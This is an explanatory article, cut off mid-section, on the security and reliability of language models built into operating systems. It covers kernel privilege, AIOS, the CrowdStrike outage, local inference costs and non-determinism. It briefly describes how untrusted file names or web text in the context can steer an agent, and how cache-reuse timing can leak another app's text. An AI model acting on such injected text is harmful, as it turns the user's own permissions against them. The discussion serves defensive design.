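# Security and reliability of language models built into the core of an operating system

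## What a kernel does, and four ways of building a language model into it

An operating system, such as Windows, Android or Linux, runs a computer's hardware and shares it among programs. Its core is the kernel, which controls the hardware, the memory and the running programs, and every other program depends on it. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, piece by piece. Since 2023 researchers have proposed several ways of combining language models with operating systems, and Microsoft and Google are now adding assistants that run on language models to Windows and Android.

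People describe many of these projects as putting AI "in the kernel" or making it "the kernel", but these phrases cover four different designs. In one, a programming mistake could expose the whole machine, while in another the model has no more power than any program the user installs. Telling the designs apart takes some knowledge of what a kernel does.

### The kernel and its guarantees

A processor runs code in one of at least two modes. In kernel mode, code may execute any instruction the chip has, write to any memory address and operate the disk or the network card directly. In user mode, the chip blocks those operations. Browsers, games and text editors run in user mode, while the kernel and most device drivers run in kernel mode. Engineers also call kernel mode "ring 0" because privilege levels are numbered, with zero as the highest. If a text editor attempts a forbidden instruction,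 the processor interrupts it and passes control to the kernel, which normally shuts the editor down.

Hardware also keeps programs out of each other's memory. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual mechanism, virtual memory. The kernel divides memory into fixed-size pages, typically 4 kilobytes, and keeps a table for each running program that maps the program's addresses to physical memory. A program cannot read another program's data because no entry in its own table points to that data. The same table lets programs use more memory than the machine has. When a program tries to access a page that is on disk, the processor signals a page fault, and the kernel fetches the page and lets the program continue.

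Ordinary programs reach the disk and network through services that the kernel provides. A program requests one of these services by making a system call, such as `open()` to open a file, `read()` to read from it, or `fork()` to start a new process. The program specifies the service and its arguments, then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode at an entry point the kernel set in advance. The kernel checks the arguments and the caller's permissions, does the work, and returns to user mode. The list of system calls changes slowly. *An Agentic OS Kernel for Flexible and Enhanced Semantics* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Linux's code nearly tripled over 14 years while the number of its system calls grew by 26.7%.

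*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists what this machinery guarantees. An unprivileged user can keep files, memory, processes and communications private from other unprivileged users of the same machine. A user without special administrative rights, which Linux calls capabilities, cannot alter the kernel's memory or configuration, grant rights they do not hold, or crash or freeze the system. The guarantees assume that the hardware meets its specification, and the administrator is responsible for setting permissions properly.

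For language models, that document's exclusions matter more than its guarantees. It does not count an action as a vulnerability if the user already had the privileges to perform it. If a program running under Anna's account deletes all her photographs, the kernel has worked correctly. It separates users from each other and from itself, but by default it does not separate Anna from her own software. Phone systems narrow this gap. Android, for example, gives each app its own account, so a game cannot read a banking app's files. On a desktop computer, most programs a person starts can access most of that person's files.

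The trusted computing base is all the code and hardware that must work correctly for a system's security to hold. In Linux, it includes everything that runs in kernel mode, because no further barrier keeps a mistake there from affecting the rest of the machine. A webcam driver, for example, has the same access to memory as the code that checks file permissions. Security engineers therefore try to keep the trusted computing base small. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for a secure operating system for AI agents, takes seL4 as its model, a kernel with a code base small enough that researchers could rigorously prove its isolation and access control.

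### Language models, context and tool calls

On disk, a language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a short program that uses them. *Intro to Large Language Models* (Karpathy, 2023) describes the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which has 70 billion parameters and needs about 500 lines of C to run. At two bytes each, the parameters fill 140 gigabytes (Willison, 2023, *23rd November 2023*). A careful engineer can check the program in an afternoon, but nobody can check the parameters that way, and there is no specification against which to prove that they will produce what a user meant.

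To write text, the program runs the input through the parameters to get a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). It selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The selection is usually partly random, so the same request can produce different outputs on different runs. Engineers call this non-determinism.

The model's context is everything it takes into account when it produces a token: the developer's instructions, the user's request, earlier turns of the conversation, and any files or web pages that the surrounding software has added. The maximum length of the context is called the context window. Lin and colleagues give 128,000 tokens as an example. The context is a single sequence. The user's instruction and the text of a stranger's web page enter it in the same form, and no mechanism like a page table separates them.

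A model on its own can only output tokens. To let it act, developers wrap it in software that lists the available tools in the context, each with a name and description. The model can then produce a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list files" with the name of a folder. The software recognises the request, carries it out, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. It repeats these steps until the model produces a final answer. The model together with this loop is called an agent.

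Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, compare tool calls with system calls. In both, a less trusted party supplies a name and some arguments, and a more trusted one decides whether to act on them. They also note that tools, unlike system calls, can appear, change or vanish while the system is running. Tool calls and system calls also differ in enforcement. A program in user mode can reach the disk only through a system call, because the processor blocks every other path. A list of tools has no such enforcement of its own. If one of the tools runs arbitrary commands, the model can do whatever those commands can do, even if the rest of the list is short and looks harmless.

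### One request, without a model and with one

Suppose a user wants to delete last month's screenshots. Without a model, she opens the folder in a file manager. The file manager makes system calls to list the folder and get each file's date, and the kernel checks that her account may read the folder. She sorts by date, glances at the thumbnails, selects forty files and permanently deletes them. On Linux, the file manager then makes an `unlink` system call for each file. Each time, the kernel checks that her account may change the folder, removes the file's name from it, and frees the space once nothing else refers to the file. A driver writes the changes to the disk.

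Nowhere in this chain does the kernel handle the notion of a screenshot, or of last month. She supplied both by looking.

With an agent, she types the sentence. The software around the model adds it to the context along with the list of tools and today's date, and the model produces a call to list the Pictures folder. The software makes the same system calls that the file manager made and copies the names and dates into the context. The model's output now determines which files to delete, a choice she made by eye in the file manager. "Last month" may mean the previous calendar month or the past thirty days. `IMG_2041.png` may be a screenshot or a photograph. She might well want to keep a screenshot that she cropped and renamed "boarding pass". Despite these ambiguities, the model generates a list of forty names, and the software calls `unlink` forty times. The two routes are identical from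 those calls to the disk.

The permission check is identical too. If the list wrongly includes a photograph of her passport, the kernel deletes it, because her account has permission to do so. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems of many agents, makes the same point about business software, noting that neither Linux nor Windows has a built-in way to represent that a process exists to answer a customer's support request. The design adds checks of purpose and delegated authority in a layer above the kernel, and keeps the conventional operating system as the last line of enforcement on each machine.

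The agent's route also adds file names to the context, and whoever named the files wrote that text. A strange name that would be harmless in the file manager could therefore influence what the agent does.

### Four meanings of "kernel-level"

In the literal sense, a kernel-level model is one whose arithmetic runs in kernel mode. In *Composable OS Kernel Architectures for Autonomous Intelligence*, Singh and Kothari (2025) propose loading neural-network code into Linux as kernel modules, which are pieces of code that an administrator can add to a running kernel. They concede that these modules run with full system privileges. A wrong answer from the network can do only as much harm as the kernel's use of that answer allows, but a memory bug in the code that computes the answer can overwrite anything in the machine, however good the network's answers are.

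The model can also stay outside the kernel and write plans that the kernel executes. In IntentOS, a modified Linux that Wang and colleagues built, a program describes in words what it wants, a model in a separate component turns the description into a sequence of small kernel operations, and the kernel runs the sequence. One of their test cases deletes a batch of files, so the screenshot request could in principle be handled this way. Wang and colleagues warn that without safeguards, a bad combination of operations could crash the kernel, corrupt its data or kill processes that the caller has no right to stop.

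A third kind, the system assistant, is an agent that runs in user mode with permissions that ordinary apps cannot get. The products that companies are bringing to ordinary users are of this kind. Maruccia's *Microsoft explains how Windows 11 will become an agentic OS* describes how Microsoft gives agents their own workspaces and Windows accounts, with limited access to the user's folders, including Documents, Downloads, Desktop and Pictures. The separate account is sensible because it lets Windows distinguish the agent's requests from the user's and apply different permissions to them. But those folders are where most people keep the files they would hate to lose. According to T3's *Windows is getting its most significant upgrade in half a decade*, Microsoft is also extending its Copilot assistant so that it can act on the user's PC, and is adding containers that restrict which files and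 networks an agent can reach.

Google's version for phones, Gemini Intelligence, reads the screen and moves from app to app. *What is Gemini Intelligence* (The Indian Express, 2026) gives an example in which the assistant looks up the guest list for a barbecue, builds a menu, fills a shopping list in a grocery app and requests the user's approval before checkout. Android normally isolates these apps from one another, so an assistant that works across them needs authority that none of them has. That authority makes it a "system" component far more than any processor mode does.

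Descriptions of privilege can confuse authority over a person's data with authority over the processor. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, write that an agent's output runs "in effect at ring 0", whether it follows the user, the result of a tool or an extension from the internet. They mean that it runs with the full authority of the user's account. The processor still runs such an agent in user mode, like any other program. The phrase exaggerates, but a person with one laptop keeps nearly everything of value inside one account, so an agent that wrecks that account has done most of the damage a broken kernel could do. Li and colleagues argue that agents took on the work of an operating system in about three years, without the protections that operating systems had built up over five decades.

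In the fourth sense, "kernel" is an analogy.

### The model as operating system

Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, did much to popularize the analogy. In a post of 28 September 2023, Karpathy (2023) described language models as "the kernel process of a new Operating System". The full post, which WaytoAGI has copied, lists what this process coordinates: text, sound and images going in and out, a code interpreter, a browser, and a database for files and memory. In a talk that November, he described the context window as the computer's working memory, the disk and the internet as its storage, and tools as its peripherals. In a June 2025 talk, which Shawn Wang (2025) annotated in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, he still compared models to operating systems and to the time-shared mainframes of an earlier era.

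*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, 2023) develops the comparison at length. In its account, an operating system translates a user's command into system calls, and the kernel schedules the work, allocates resources, operates the devices through drivers and enforces security. A language model similarly breaks a request into smaller tasks and calls tools to complete them. The comparison fits the kernel's coordinating work quite well, but nothing in a model corresponds to enforcement. A kernel can refuse a program because the processor enforces the refusal, whereas a model's refusal is more text, and its effect depends on the software that receives it.

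In *AIOS*, Mei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) at Rutgers University turned the analogy into working software. The system is designed to run many agents at once on limited hardware. Agents send their requests through a library, which breaks them into what the designers call system calls, such as `llm_generate`, `mem_read` and `tool_run`. A set of modules called the AIOS kernel then carries out these calls.

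The scheduler keeps a queue for each of the other modules and decides the order of work. It can serve requests in the order they arrive, or rotate among them in short time slices so that one long request does not delay the rest. The system treats each model as a "core", by analogy with processor cores, and uses the same interface for local and remote models.

Rotation requires stopping a model in the middle of an answer. The context manager saves the unfinished output and restores it when the request's turn comes again. If the model runs locally, the manager can also save the intermediate state of the search for the next tokens. For a commercial model behind a remote interface, it saves only the text so far. An ordinary kernel also saves a program's state when it switches to another program, but it saves the exact contents of the processor's registers.

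In AIOS, an agent's "memory" is its history, which consists of its conversation with the model and the results of its tool calls. The memory manager gives each agent a block of RAM small enough that the whole history still fits into the model's context window. When the block passes a set limit (80% full by default), the manager moves the least used items to disk, much as virtual memory does. The storage manager keeps persistent data in ordinary files and in a vector database, which retrieves text by similarity of meaning.

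The tool manager loads a tool when an agent requests it, checks the parameters before running it, and counts how many copies are already running to keep two agents from using a tool at the same time if it supports only one.

The last component, the access manager, assigns agents to privilege groups and looks them up in a table before it lets one agent read another's history. It also asks the user to confirm irreversible operations, such as deleting or overwriting a file or changing privileges. A request to delete screenshots through AIOS should therefore trigger a confirmation prompt. This is useful, but the user still has to notice the passport photograph in a list of forty file names.

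None of these modules runs in kernel mode. Mei and colleagues state that the AIOS kernel does not deal with hardware directly and relies on the operating system's own calls. A deletion that starts in AIOS ends as the same `unlink` call that the file manager uses, and the operating system's kernel checks the same account's permissions in both cases. Agents can also bypass AIOS and send requests straight to that kernel. It has no record of AIOS's privilege groups, so the groups restrict only agents that use the AIOS library as intended.

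The main reported result for AIOS, a speed-up of as much as 2.1 times, is now of historical interest. Mei and colleagues ran up to 250 agents at once against a single small model, either Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters or Mistral with 7 billion, on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The model could handle one request at a time. Without AIOS, agents sent their requests anyway, ran out of graphics memory and tried again, whereas AIOS put the requests in a queue. On one set of programming problems, the total time fell from 152.1 minutes to 74.2 when the scheduler served requests in order of arrival, and to 77.3 when it rotated among them. This is good evidence that queueing is faster than repeatedly failing and retrying, but it does not carry over to a server that processes many requests together, and it has no bearing on security.

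AIOS also changed the analogy. Ge and colleagues had cast the model as the kernel, but AIOS, which shares several authors with that earlier paper, treats the model as a processor core and the kernel as conventional software around it. In a survey of this literature, Lin and colleagues consider the disagreement over whether a model resembles a processor or an operating system to be its central confusion. They propose dividing every such system into probabilistic computation and deterministic control. Karpathy seems to have moved toward the processor view too. According to notes on the website Seven Mental, he restated the analogy in March 2026 with the model as processor and the agent as kernel.

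For security, a language model is a poor fit for the role of either kernel or processor, because it sometimes produces wrong answers and a stranger's text can influence it. Kernels and processors both belong to the trusted computing base, and Linux's guarantees assume a chip that follows its specification. Sharma and Shah put the model outside the trusted computing base and treat its outputs as proposals, which deterministic code accepts or refuses. They also state that their design does not require the kernel to run a model. Their model is therefore something like an ordinary application, whose requests for services may be refused, and this is a safer comparison to build on than Karpathy's.

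The four designs differ most in how far a failure can spread:

| What "kernel-level" means | Where the model sits | What an error or an attack could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The model's arithmetic runs in kernel mode | Inside the kernel | Through a bug in the code: all memory, every user's files, every device. Through a wrong answer: whatever the kernel uses the answer for |
| The model writes plans that the kernel executes | Outside the kernel, which runs its output | With sound checks, anything the requesting program could already do. With a gap in the checks, the kernel itself |
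| The model is a system assistant | In user mode or on a remote server, with special permissions | The files, apps, screen contents and online accounts open to the assistant. The kernel stays intact unless the attacker has a separate flaw to exploit |
| "Kernel" is an analogy, as in AIOS | In an ordinary program or on a remote server | Whatever the account running the agent software can touch, including through its tools |

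## Where the computation runs: kernel mode, the user's device or a remote server

### Neural networks as kernel modules

Singh and Kothari propose running neural networks in kernel mode, starting with a kernel module that adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides two integers. Programs reach it through a new system call, number 548. A second module multiplies matrices, which is most of the computation in a neural network. The design then adds separate modules for images, language, sound and sensor readings, and finally a machine-learning subsystem inside Linux that they call KernelAGI.

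The subsystem reserves a 512 MB pool of memory for networks and their data, divides it into 4-kilobyte blocks and tracks which blocks are free. It also adds a scheduler class, a category of tasks with its own rules for getting processor time. Machine-learning tasks wait in their own queue, run in batches, and can drop in priority if they use too many processor cycles. Another component gives kernel code access to the graphics chip (GPU), which does matrix arithmetic much faster than the main processor.

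Singh and Kothari want to run neural networks inside the kernel for speed. Every system call requires a switch into kernel mode and back, and the kernel often copies data between its own memory and the program's. A network inside the kernel could read a camera's output where the driver stored it and avoid both steps. They report lower latency (delay) than with user-mode GPU drivers but publish no timings.

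Floating-point arithmetic is one obstacle to running a language model in the kernel. Neural networks calculate mostly in floating point, the computer's format for numbers with fractions, and the processor keeps those numbers in separate registers. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Floating-point API*, kernel code normally may not use these registers. When a program makes a system call, the registers still hold its unfinished calculations, and leaving them alone means the kernel doesn't have to save and restore them on every call. A driver can use the registers if it saves their contents first and restores them afterwards, but the kernel may be unable to switch to another task in the meantime, so the documentation advises keeping these stretches short. A language model performs billions of floating-point operations for every token. A kernel module running one would have to hold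 the processor for a long time or else stop and restart constantly, and each restart would use up some of the time that running in the kernel is meant to save.

Memory is another obstacle. Singh and Kothari request the pool through `kmalloc`, the kernel's usual allocation function, which returns a single unbroken block of physical memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Memory Allocation Guide* recommends `kmalloc` for objects smaller than a page and suggests other functions, such as `vmalloc`, for large ones. On an ordinary PC, one `kmalloc` request is limited to a few megabytes, so a request for the 512 MB pool would fail. `vmalloc` can assemble that much from scattered pages, but Linux never moves kernel memory to disk, so the pool would occupy half a gigabyte of RAM for as long as it existed.

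Half a gigabyte is also very little memory for a language model. If developers compress each parameter, or weight, to 4 bits (half a byte), the pool's 536,870,912 bytes hold about 1.07 billion weights, with no room left for the context. The Llama model in the AIOS experiments, which is small by current standards, has 8 billion weights and would fill about seven and a half such pools.

The kernel also lacks the necessary software. PyTorch, TensorFlow and the libraries they use to drive GPUs run in user mode, so someone would have to write kernel versions of them. Singh and Kothari acknowledge this, yet their GPU code copies data with `cudaMemcpy`, a function from Nvidia's user-mode library that kernel code cannot call. They also warn that a neural network running in the kernel could block the routines that respond to the disk or the keyboard. If it crashed, developers would have little more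 than log messages to work from.

*Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (Dubeyko, 2026) responds to several of the same problems with a different design. Dubeyko, of IBM, calls running models directly in the kernel "very problematic" and expects a model rewritten to avoid floating point to lose accuracy. In the prototype, the model runs in an ordinary process, and the kernel contains only a proxy that passes data to the model and receives its recommendations.

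The proxy also controls how far the kernel relies on those recommendations. At first it tries them on some operations and measures the results. If they are good enough, it uses them for half of all operations, and it adopts them fully only once they beat the human-written algorithms. In an emergency, such as very high load or useless advice, the kernel runs without the model. Dubeyko has built the interface but has not yet tested it on real workloads. The fallback is still a sound idea for any such system, because the kernel can use a conventional algorithm when the model fails.

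*Neural Memory Orchestration* (2026) runs its neural network on a separate Nvidia board, connected to the computer by Ethernet. A small program in the Linux kernel records page faults, and an ordinary process collects the records for the program under study. The kernel program uses eBPF, a Linux facility that checks a program for unsafe memory access before letting it run in kernel mode. The developers limited the kernel program to reading, packing and writing each record, partly to keep that check simple.

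Some learned models run inside the kernel. The earlier work that Dubeyko reviews includes decision trees and small neural networks that detect ransomware, and a system called LiteFlow that runs a neural network in the path of internet traffic but trains it in user mode. These models are tiny, and none is a language model. They have to answer very quickly, so the time a mode switch takes matters.

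### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a data file for CrowdStrike's security product Falcon crashed a large number of Windows computers, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Falcon includes a kernel driver, which lets it monitor every new process and file change, and block malware before it runs. The driver loads early in startup so that it can monitor other software as soon as that software starts.

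CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the rules in the file and the code that applied them. The rules were for spotting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. Each rule could test 21 values, but the code supplied only 20. This mismatch had existed since February and did no harm, because every earlier rule accepted anything as the 21st value and the code never looked at it. One of the two rules that CrowdStrike sent out on 19 July tested the 21st value, so the driver read past the end of a list of 20 items and landed on an invalid address. Windows would have closed an ordinary program that did this, but it stopped the whole machine because the fault was in kernel mode.

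Several checks should have caught the mistake. A validation program examined the new rules, but it also assumed there would be 21 values. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases accepted anything in the last position. Microsoft had certified the driver, but certification covers only the data files that exist at the time, and CrowdStrike sent new ones between releases. CrowdStrike also sent the faulty file to customers without trying it on a small group first.

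*The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, under 1% of all Windows machines. Ten days after the outage, CrowdStrike had about 99% of its Windows installations back online.

Falcon also contains machine-learning models, but they played no part in the outage. The case matters for language models because the file that caused it was data. CrowdStrike stresses that the file was configuration and that the driver's code had not changed. A model's weights are data too. The file that holds them typically also gives the number of layers and the size of each, and the software that loads the file uses those figures to calculate where to read. In a kernel module, one wrong figure and a missing check would be enough to cause the same kind of crash. A bug that made the module write to the wrong place, rather than only read from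 it as CrowdStrike's driver did, could do far more damage.

Microsoft has since spent two years working to let security products run outside the kernel. It met with security companies in September 2024, and its *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced a private preview of a platform that would let their products run in user mode. The platform became generally available for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, Windows itself now monitors files, processes, the registry (its database of settings) and other system objects, and notifies the security product, which can then block an action. If the product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has recovery mechanisms to get the machine running again.

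Few customers benefit yet. Bitdefender and Sophos plan their first versions for the end of 2026, and CrowdStrike for early 2027. CrowdStrike describes the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" in Falcon, which suggests that it will keep its kernel driver. ilSoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* confirms that Microsoft has not banned kernel drivers in general, though it is encouraging manufacturers to move other kinds of driver to user mode. The article also notes that a security product in user mode can still freeze, slow the machine down or apply a wrong rule. These failures are easier to contain and recover from outside the kernel, and the same would be true of a language model's failures.

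### Memory and speed on the user's own device

A language model can also run in user mode on the user's device, as an ordinary process or a background service. This is local inference. The memory it needs has two main parts, the weights and the context cache:

weight memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

cache memory in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens in the context

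The cache saves the model from repeating work. The model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer computes two lists of numbers for it, a key and a value. When the model processes a later token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to take information from them. The cache stores both lists, which is why the formula includes a 2. Each list is split into parts, one per "head", and different heads can pick up different relationships in the text.

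At 4 bits per weight, the weights of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 take up 4 GB. The model has 32 layers, with 8 key-value heads of size 128 per layer, so at 2 bytes per number its key-value cache needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. A context of 8,192 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, adds 1.07 GB.

Memory also limits speed. To produce one token, the processor has to read essentially all the weights, and the cache with them. On most personal devices this takes longer than the arithmetic, which gives an upper limit:

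tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that the memory can deliver each second. For a laptop with 100 GB per second, a reasonable round figure, the 8-billion-parameter model works out as follows:

| Context | Cache | Weights and cache | Shortest time per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few words | Almost nothing | 4.0 GB | 40 milliseconds |
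| 8,192 tokens | 1.07 GB | 5.07 GB | 51 milliseconds |
| 128,000 tokens | 16.8 GB | 20.8 GB | 208 milliseconds |

A simple system call takes roughly 0.2 microseconds on a modern processor. With 8,192 tokens in the context, one token takes about 250,000 times as long, so even a hundred system calls per token would account for only 0.04% of the time. This removes most of the case for running a language model in the kernel. Singh and Kothari's argument holds for a network small enough to finish in a microsecond or two, because a mode switch is then a noticeable share of the total time. For a language model, avoiding the switch saves almost no time, and running in the kernel makes every bug in the model's code a kernel bug.

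By the same figures, a model is slow for a part of an operating system. In the screenshot example, writing forty file names at about 10 tokens each, or 400 tokens in total, would take this laptop around 20 seconds. The forty `unlink` calls that follow would normally take a few milliseconds. In IntentOS, any program that makes a request has a similar wait for the model.

The model also has to process its input before it can write anything. It can process many input tokens together, so arithmetic speed limits this step. Each token takes roughly two operations per weight, which is 16 billion operations per token for this model and 131 trillion for 8,192 tokens. A chip that sustains 10 trillion operations per second would need 13 seconds. An assistant that reads files and screens takes in far more text than it writes, so its users may spend much of their time waiting for this step. The cache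 shortens the wait, because after each tool call the model only has to process the new text.

Developers can run models more efficiently on the same hardware in several ways. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given token. The whole model must still fit in memory, but the processor reads only the active parts. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so one pass through the large model's weights can produce more than one token. *Advancing the Quality-Efficiency Frontier for Coding AI on Windows PCs* (Vijayan, 2026) describes how Microsoft combines speculative decoding with low-bit quantization, which stores each weight in only a few bits.

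### What Windows PCs and phones run

Microsoft's largest recent step toward running models on PCs is MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, a programming model that used to run only in the cloud. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Takes AI Directly To PCs With New Coding Model* (2026) reports that it has 137 billion parameters, stored at 3 bits each, and takes up about 53 GB of memory on a PC, close to the 51 GB the formula gives for the weights. Mynavi News' *WindowsはAIエージェント時代へ 「Hybrid Intelligence」でローカルとクラウドのAI統合* (2026) reports that only 6.8 billion parameters are active per token. The processor therefore reads about 2.6 GB of weights per token, less than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. If the hypothetical laptop had room for the model, each token would take at least 26 milliseconds with a short context.

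Most PCs do not have enough memory to run Microsoft's local coding model well. Microsoft recommends more than 120 GB, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、ローカル実行できるコーディングAIを公開* (2026). The memory beyond the model's own 53 GB is presumably for the cache, which has to cover a context of up to 256,000 tokens, and for the developer's other programs. Microsoft requires only 16 GB in a Copilot+ PC, its category of computers for local AI.

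A machine that meets the recommendation is expensive. Microsoft's new Surface Laptop Ultra, built around Nvidia's RTX Spark chip, starts at $2,599 according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft and Nvidia launch Surface Laptop Ultra with RTX Spark*, but the version with 128 GB costs $5,899. The Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a desktop for developers, costs $5,999. Exame (2026) attributes the high prices partly to a shortage of memory chips, which has helped raise the price of Nvidia's comparable DGX Spark by about 75% since its launch, to $6,950. When Microsoft began promoting AI on PCs about two years earlier, most laptops cost less than $2,000.

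Microsoft plans to run other large models on RTX Spark PCs, including the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash. At 3 bits per weight, that model would need about 107 GB and would barely fit on even the top Surface. These models are for developers with expensive machines. For Copilot+ PCs more broadly, Microsoft announced in October 2026 that Copilot would be able to use local models and, with permission, the user's files and recent activity. It is introducing these features over the following months, with timing that varies by device and market.

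Phone makers began with far smaller models. The model Apple opened to app developers in 2025 has about 3 billion parameters at roughly 2 bits each, or around 0.75 GB of weights. On Android, a system service called AICore runs Google's Gemini Nano on behalf of apps. Its first versions, from December 2023, had 1.8 and 3.25 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or 0.9 and 1.6 GB. Models of this size are suited to summarizing a message or suggesting a reply, and a phone can keep one in memory without closing every other app.

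Local inference also drains the battery. Suppose a laptop has a 60 watt-hour battery and draws an extra 30 watts while the model is writing. The 20-second list of screenshots would use about 0.3% of a full charge, but an agent that worked continuously would empty the battery in two hours, even if the laptop did nothing else. It would also compete with the user's other programs, because a model that runs at the limit of the memory's bandwidth leaves little for a video call or a game. In JC's *Microsoft transforma o Windows em plataforma para inteligência híbrida*, Microsoft describes its aim as keeping the AI responsive while leaving room for everything else on the PC.

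### Sharing one model between apps

If ten apps each loaded their own copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, the weights alone would take up 40 GB. An operating system can load them once and let every app send requests to the same service. This memory saving is the main practical reason for making the model part of the system. The weights are easy to share safely because nobody needs to change them, so the kernel can mark their pages as read-only, as it already does for shared program libraries.

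The context cache is built from what the apps have sent, so a bug that mixed up two caches could let one app's text affect another app's answers, or even appear in them. Page tables keep the apps' memory separate, but they can't prevent this bug because the service handles every app's data in a single process. Keeping that data separate depends on the service's own code.

Even a service without such bugs can leak information through timing. To save work, it may keep the cache for a piece of text and reuse it when another request begins with the same words. Reading 8,192 tokens takes 13 seconds in the example above, while reusing a cache takes almost no time. An app could therefore submit a text and measure how long the model takes to start answering. A fast reply would reveal that another app had recently sent a request beginning with the same text, such as a particular confidential document.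 Security engineers call this a side channel, since the information escapes through the system's behaviour, which no permission check covers. The attacker has to guess the text first, so the method is useless for most private messages. It works better for standard letters and forms, where only a name or number is unknown and the app can try one possibility after another.

The service can close this channel by never reusing one app's cache for another. This loses some speed when two apps send the same text, but that should be uncommon on a personal device, except for instructions that the system itself adds. Those contain no secrets, so their cache can stay shared.

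A shared model also makes denial of service easier. An app that keeps submitting long texts can occupy the model for minutes while every other app, including the system assistant, has to wait. Even without malicious intent, a badly written note-taking app that summarizes the user's whole archive after every change would have the same effect. Each context also needs its own cache, about 1 GB for 8,192 tokens, so a few busy apps can fill the memory.

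Operating systems already have methods for this kind of problem. The service can limit how much each app may send, give priority to the app on the screen, and rotate among requests as the AIOS scheduler does. Rotation takes up memory or time, because the cache of each paused request is a gigabyte and must either stay in memory or move to disk and back.

Where the service runs also affects what happens when it fails. If a malformed request crashes a user-mode service, every app loses its unfinished answers, and the system can restart the service within seconds. In kernel mode, the same request could crash the whole computer.

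### Falling back to a remote server

A model that fits on an ordinary laptop or phone is much less capable than the largest models on remote servers. Most of the gap comes from the larger number of parameters and greater computing power that a server can use for each request. Compression explains only a small part, at least for programming. Microsoft reports that the 3-bit version of MAI-Code-1.1-Flash performs about as well as the full-precision version on two coding tests, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Those results are weak evidence about other tasks, such as finding the photograph of a passport among forty images.

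Microsoft's approach, which it calls "hybrid intelligence", uses both local and cloud models. Software called a router sends each task to a local model or to the cloud. In a demonstration in October 2026, GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, used a local model for a simple tidying job and a cloud model and several local models for a more complex one. According to HotHardware's *Windows, Surface And RTX Spark Event*, Copilot in Windows will also use the cloud for complex tasks and will be able to work offline for more sensitive ones.

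The motive for running models locally is partly financial. The user pays only for electricity when a local model handles a request, and Microsoft uses no server time. Exame, citing Bloomberg, reports that Microsoft sees a chance to move work from its own data centres to machines that customers have paid for.

Privacy depends on the router's decision, because anything in the context can leave the device when a request goes to a server. An assistant's context may include file names, documents and the contents of the screen. The difficulty of a request and the sensitivity of its data are separate, and they can conflict. Renaming a tax return is easy, so it can be done on the device. Checking the return for mistakes is hard, so a router that considers only difficulty would send the return to a server. A safer router would apply the user's rules about data first, then choose among the models those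 rules allow. The user would sometimes get a worse answer from the local model, or no answer.

In another Microsoft demonstration, its Autopilot agent read an email from an accountant, found the necessary tax documents in several places on the PC, collected them in one folder, renamed them, and attached them as a ZIP file to a message for the accountant. Microsoft says that a local model did the sorting and renaming and that this step sent no tax information to the cloud. The task still required the documents to leave the PC as an email attachment, so local inference protects data only from the company that would otherwise run the model remotely. It would not have stopped the agent from picking the wrong file or the wrong recipient.

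A remote model also makes part of the operating system depend on the network and on someone else's servers. The connection adds a delay, although a server with much faster memory can often make up for it on a long answer. Losing the connection is a harder problem, because the assistant then has to refuse the request or give it to the local model, which may interpret "last month's screenshots" differently from the remote one. If the assistant then deletes files, the user should at least be able to see which model chose them.

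## Non-determinism: when the same request can lead to different actions

Two models can interpret "last month's screenshots" differently, and because of non-determinism, so can a single model on two runs of the same request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) treat two runs as the same only if they share the model, the hardware and software that run it, the context text and the random number generator's starting state. Under these conditions, a deterministic system computes bit-for-bit identical scores for the candidate tokens and so writes the same text.

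### What non-determinism is not

Non-determinism is distinct from error. A model can misread "last month" the same way every time, and two different summaries of a letter can both be accurate.

Sensitivity to wording is also separate from non-determinism, because the input changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who might write "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". It scores an agent's response to such paraphrases separately from its consistency when the wording stays the same.

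A software update can also change the output. Apple includes a language model in its operating systems. In *Deep dive into the Foundation Models framework* (2025), Apple tells developers that even the setting for repeatable output gives the same results only within one version of the model. The model changed with iOS 26.4 and again with iOS 27, and Apple asks developers in *Foundation Models updates* to retest their prompts each time.

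Two phones with the same version of an operating system can run different models. In *Foundation Models tool-calling differs significantly*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer ran the same 50 cases on two phones with the same test version of iOS 27. An iPhone 16 completed 30 of them and made 222 tool calls, while an iPhone 17 Pro Max completed 49 with 67 calls. An Apple employee explained that the first phone runs a model with 3 billion parameters and the second one with 20 billion. Operating systems exist partly to hide such differences between devices, which is why a call to `open()` means the same thing on both phones.

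### Random sampling

At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. The software divides the scores by a number called the temperature, T, and converts them into probabilities:

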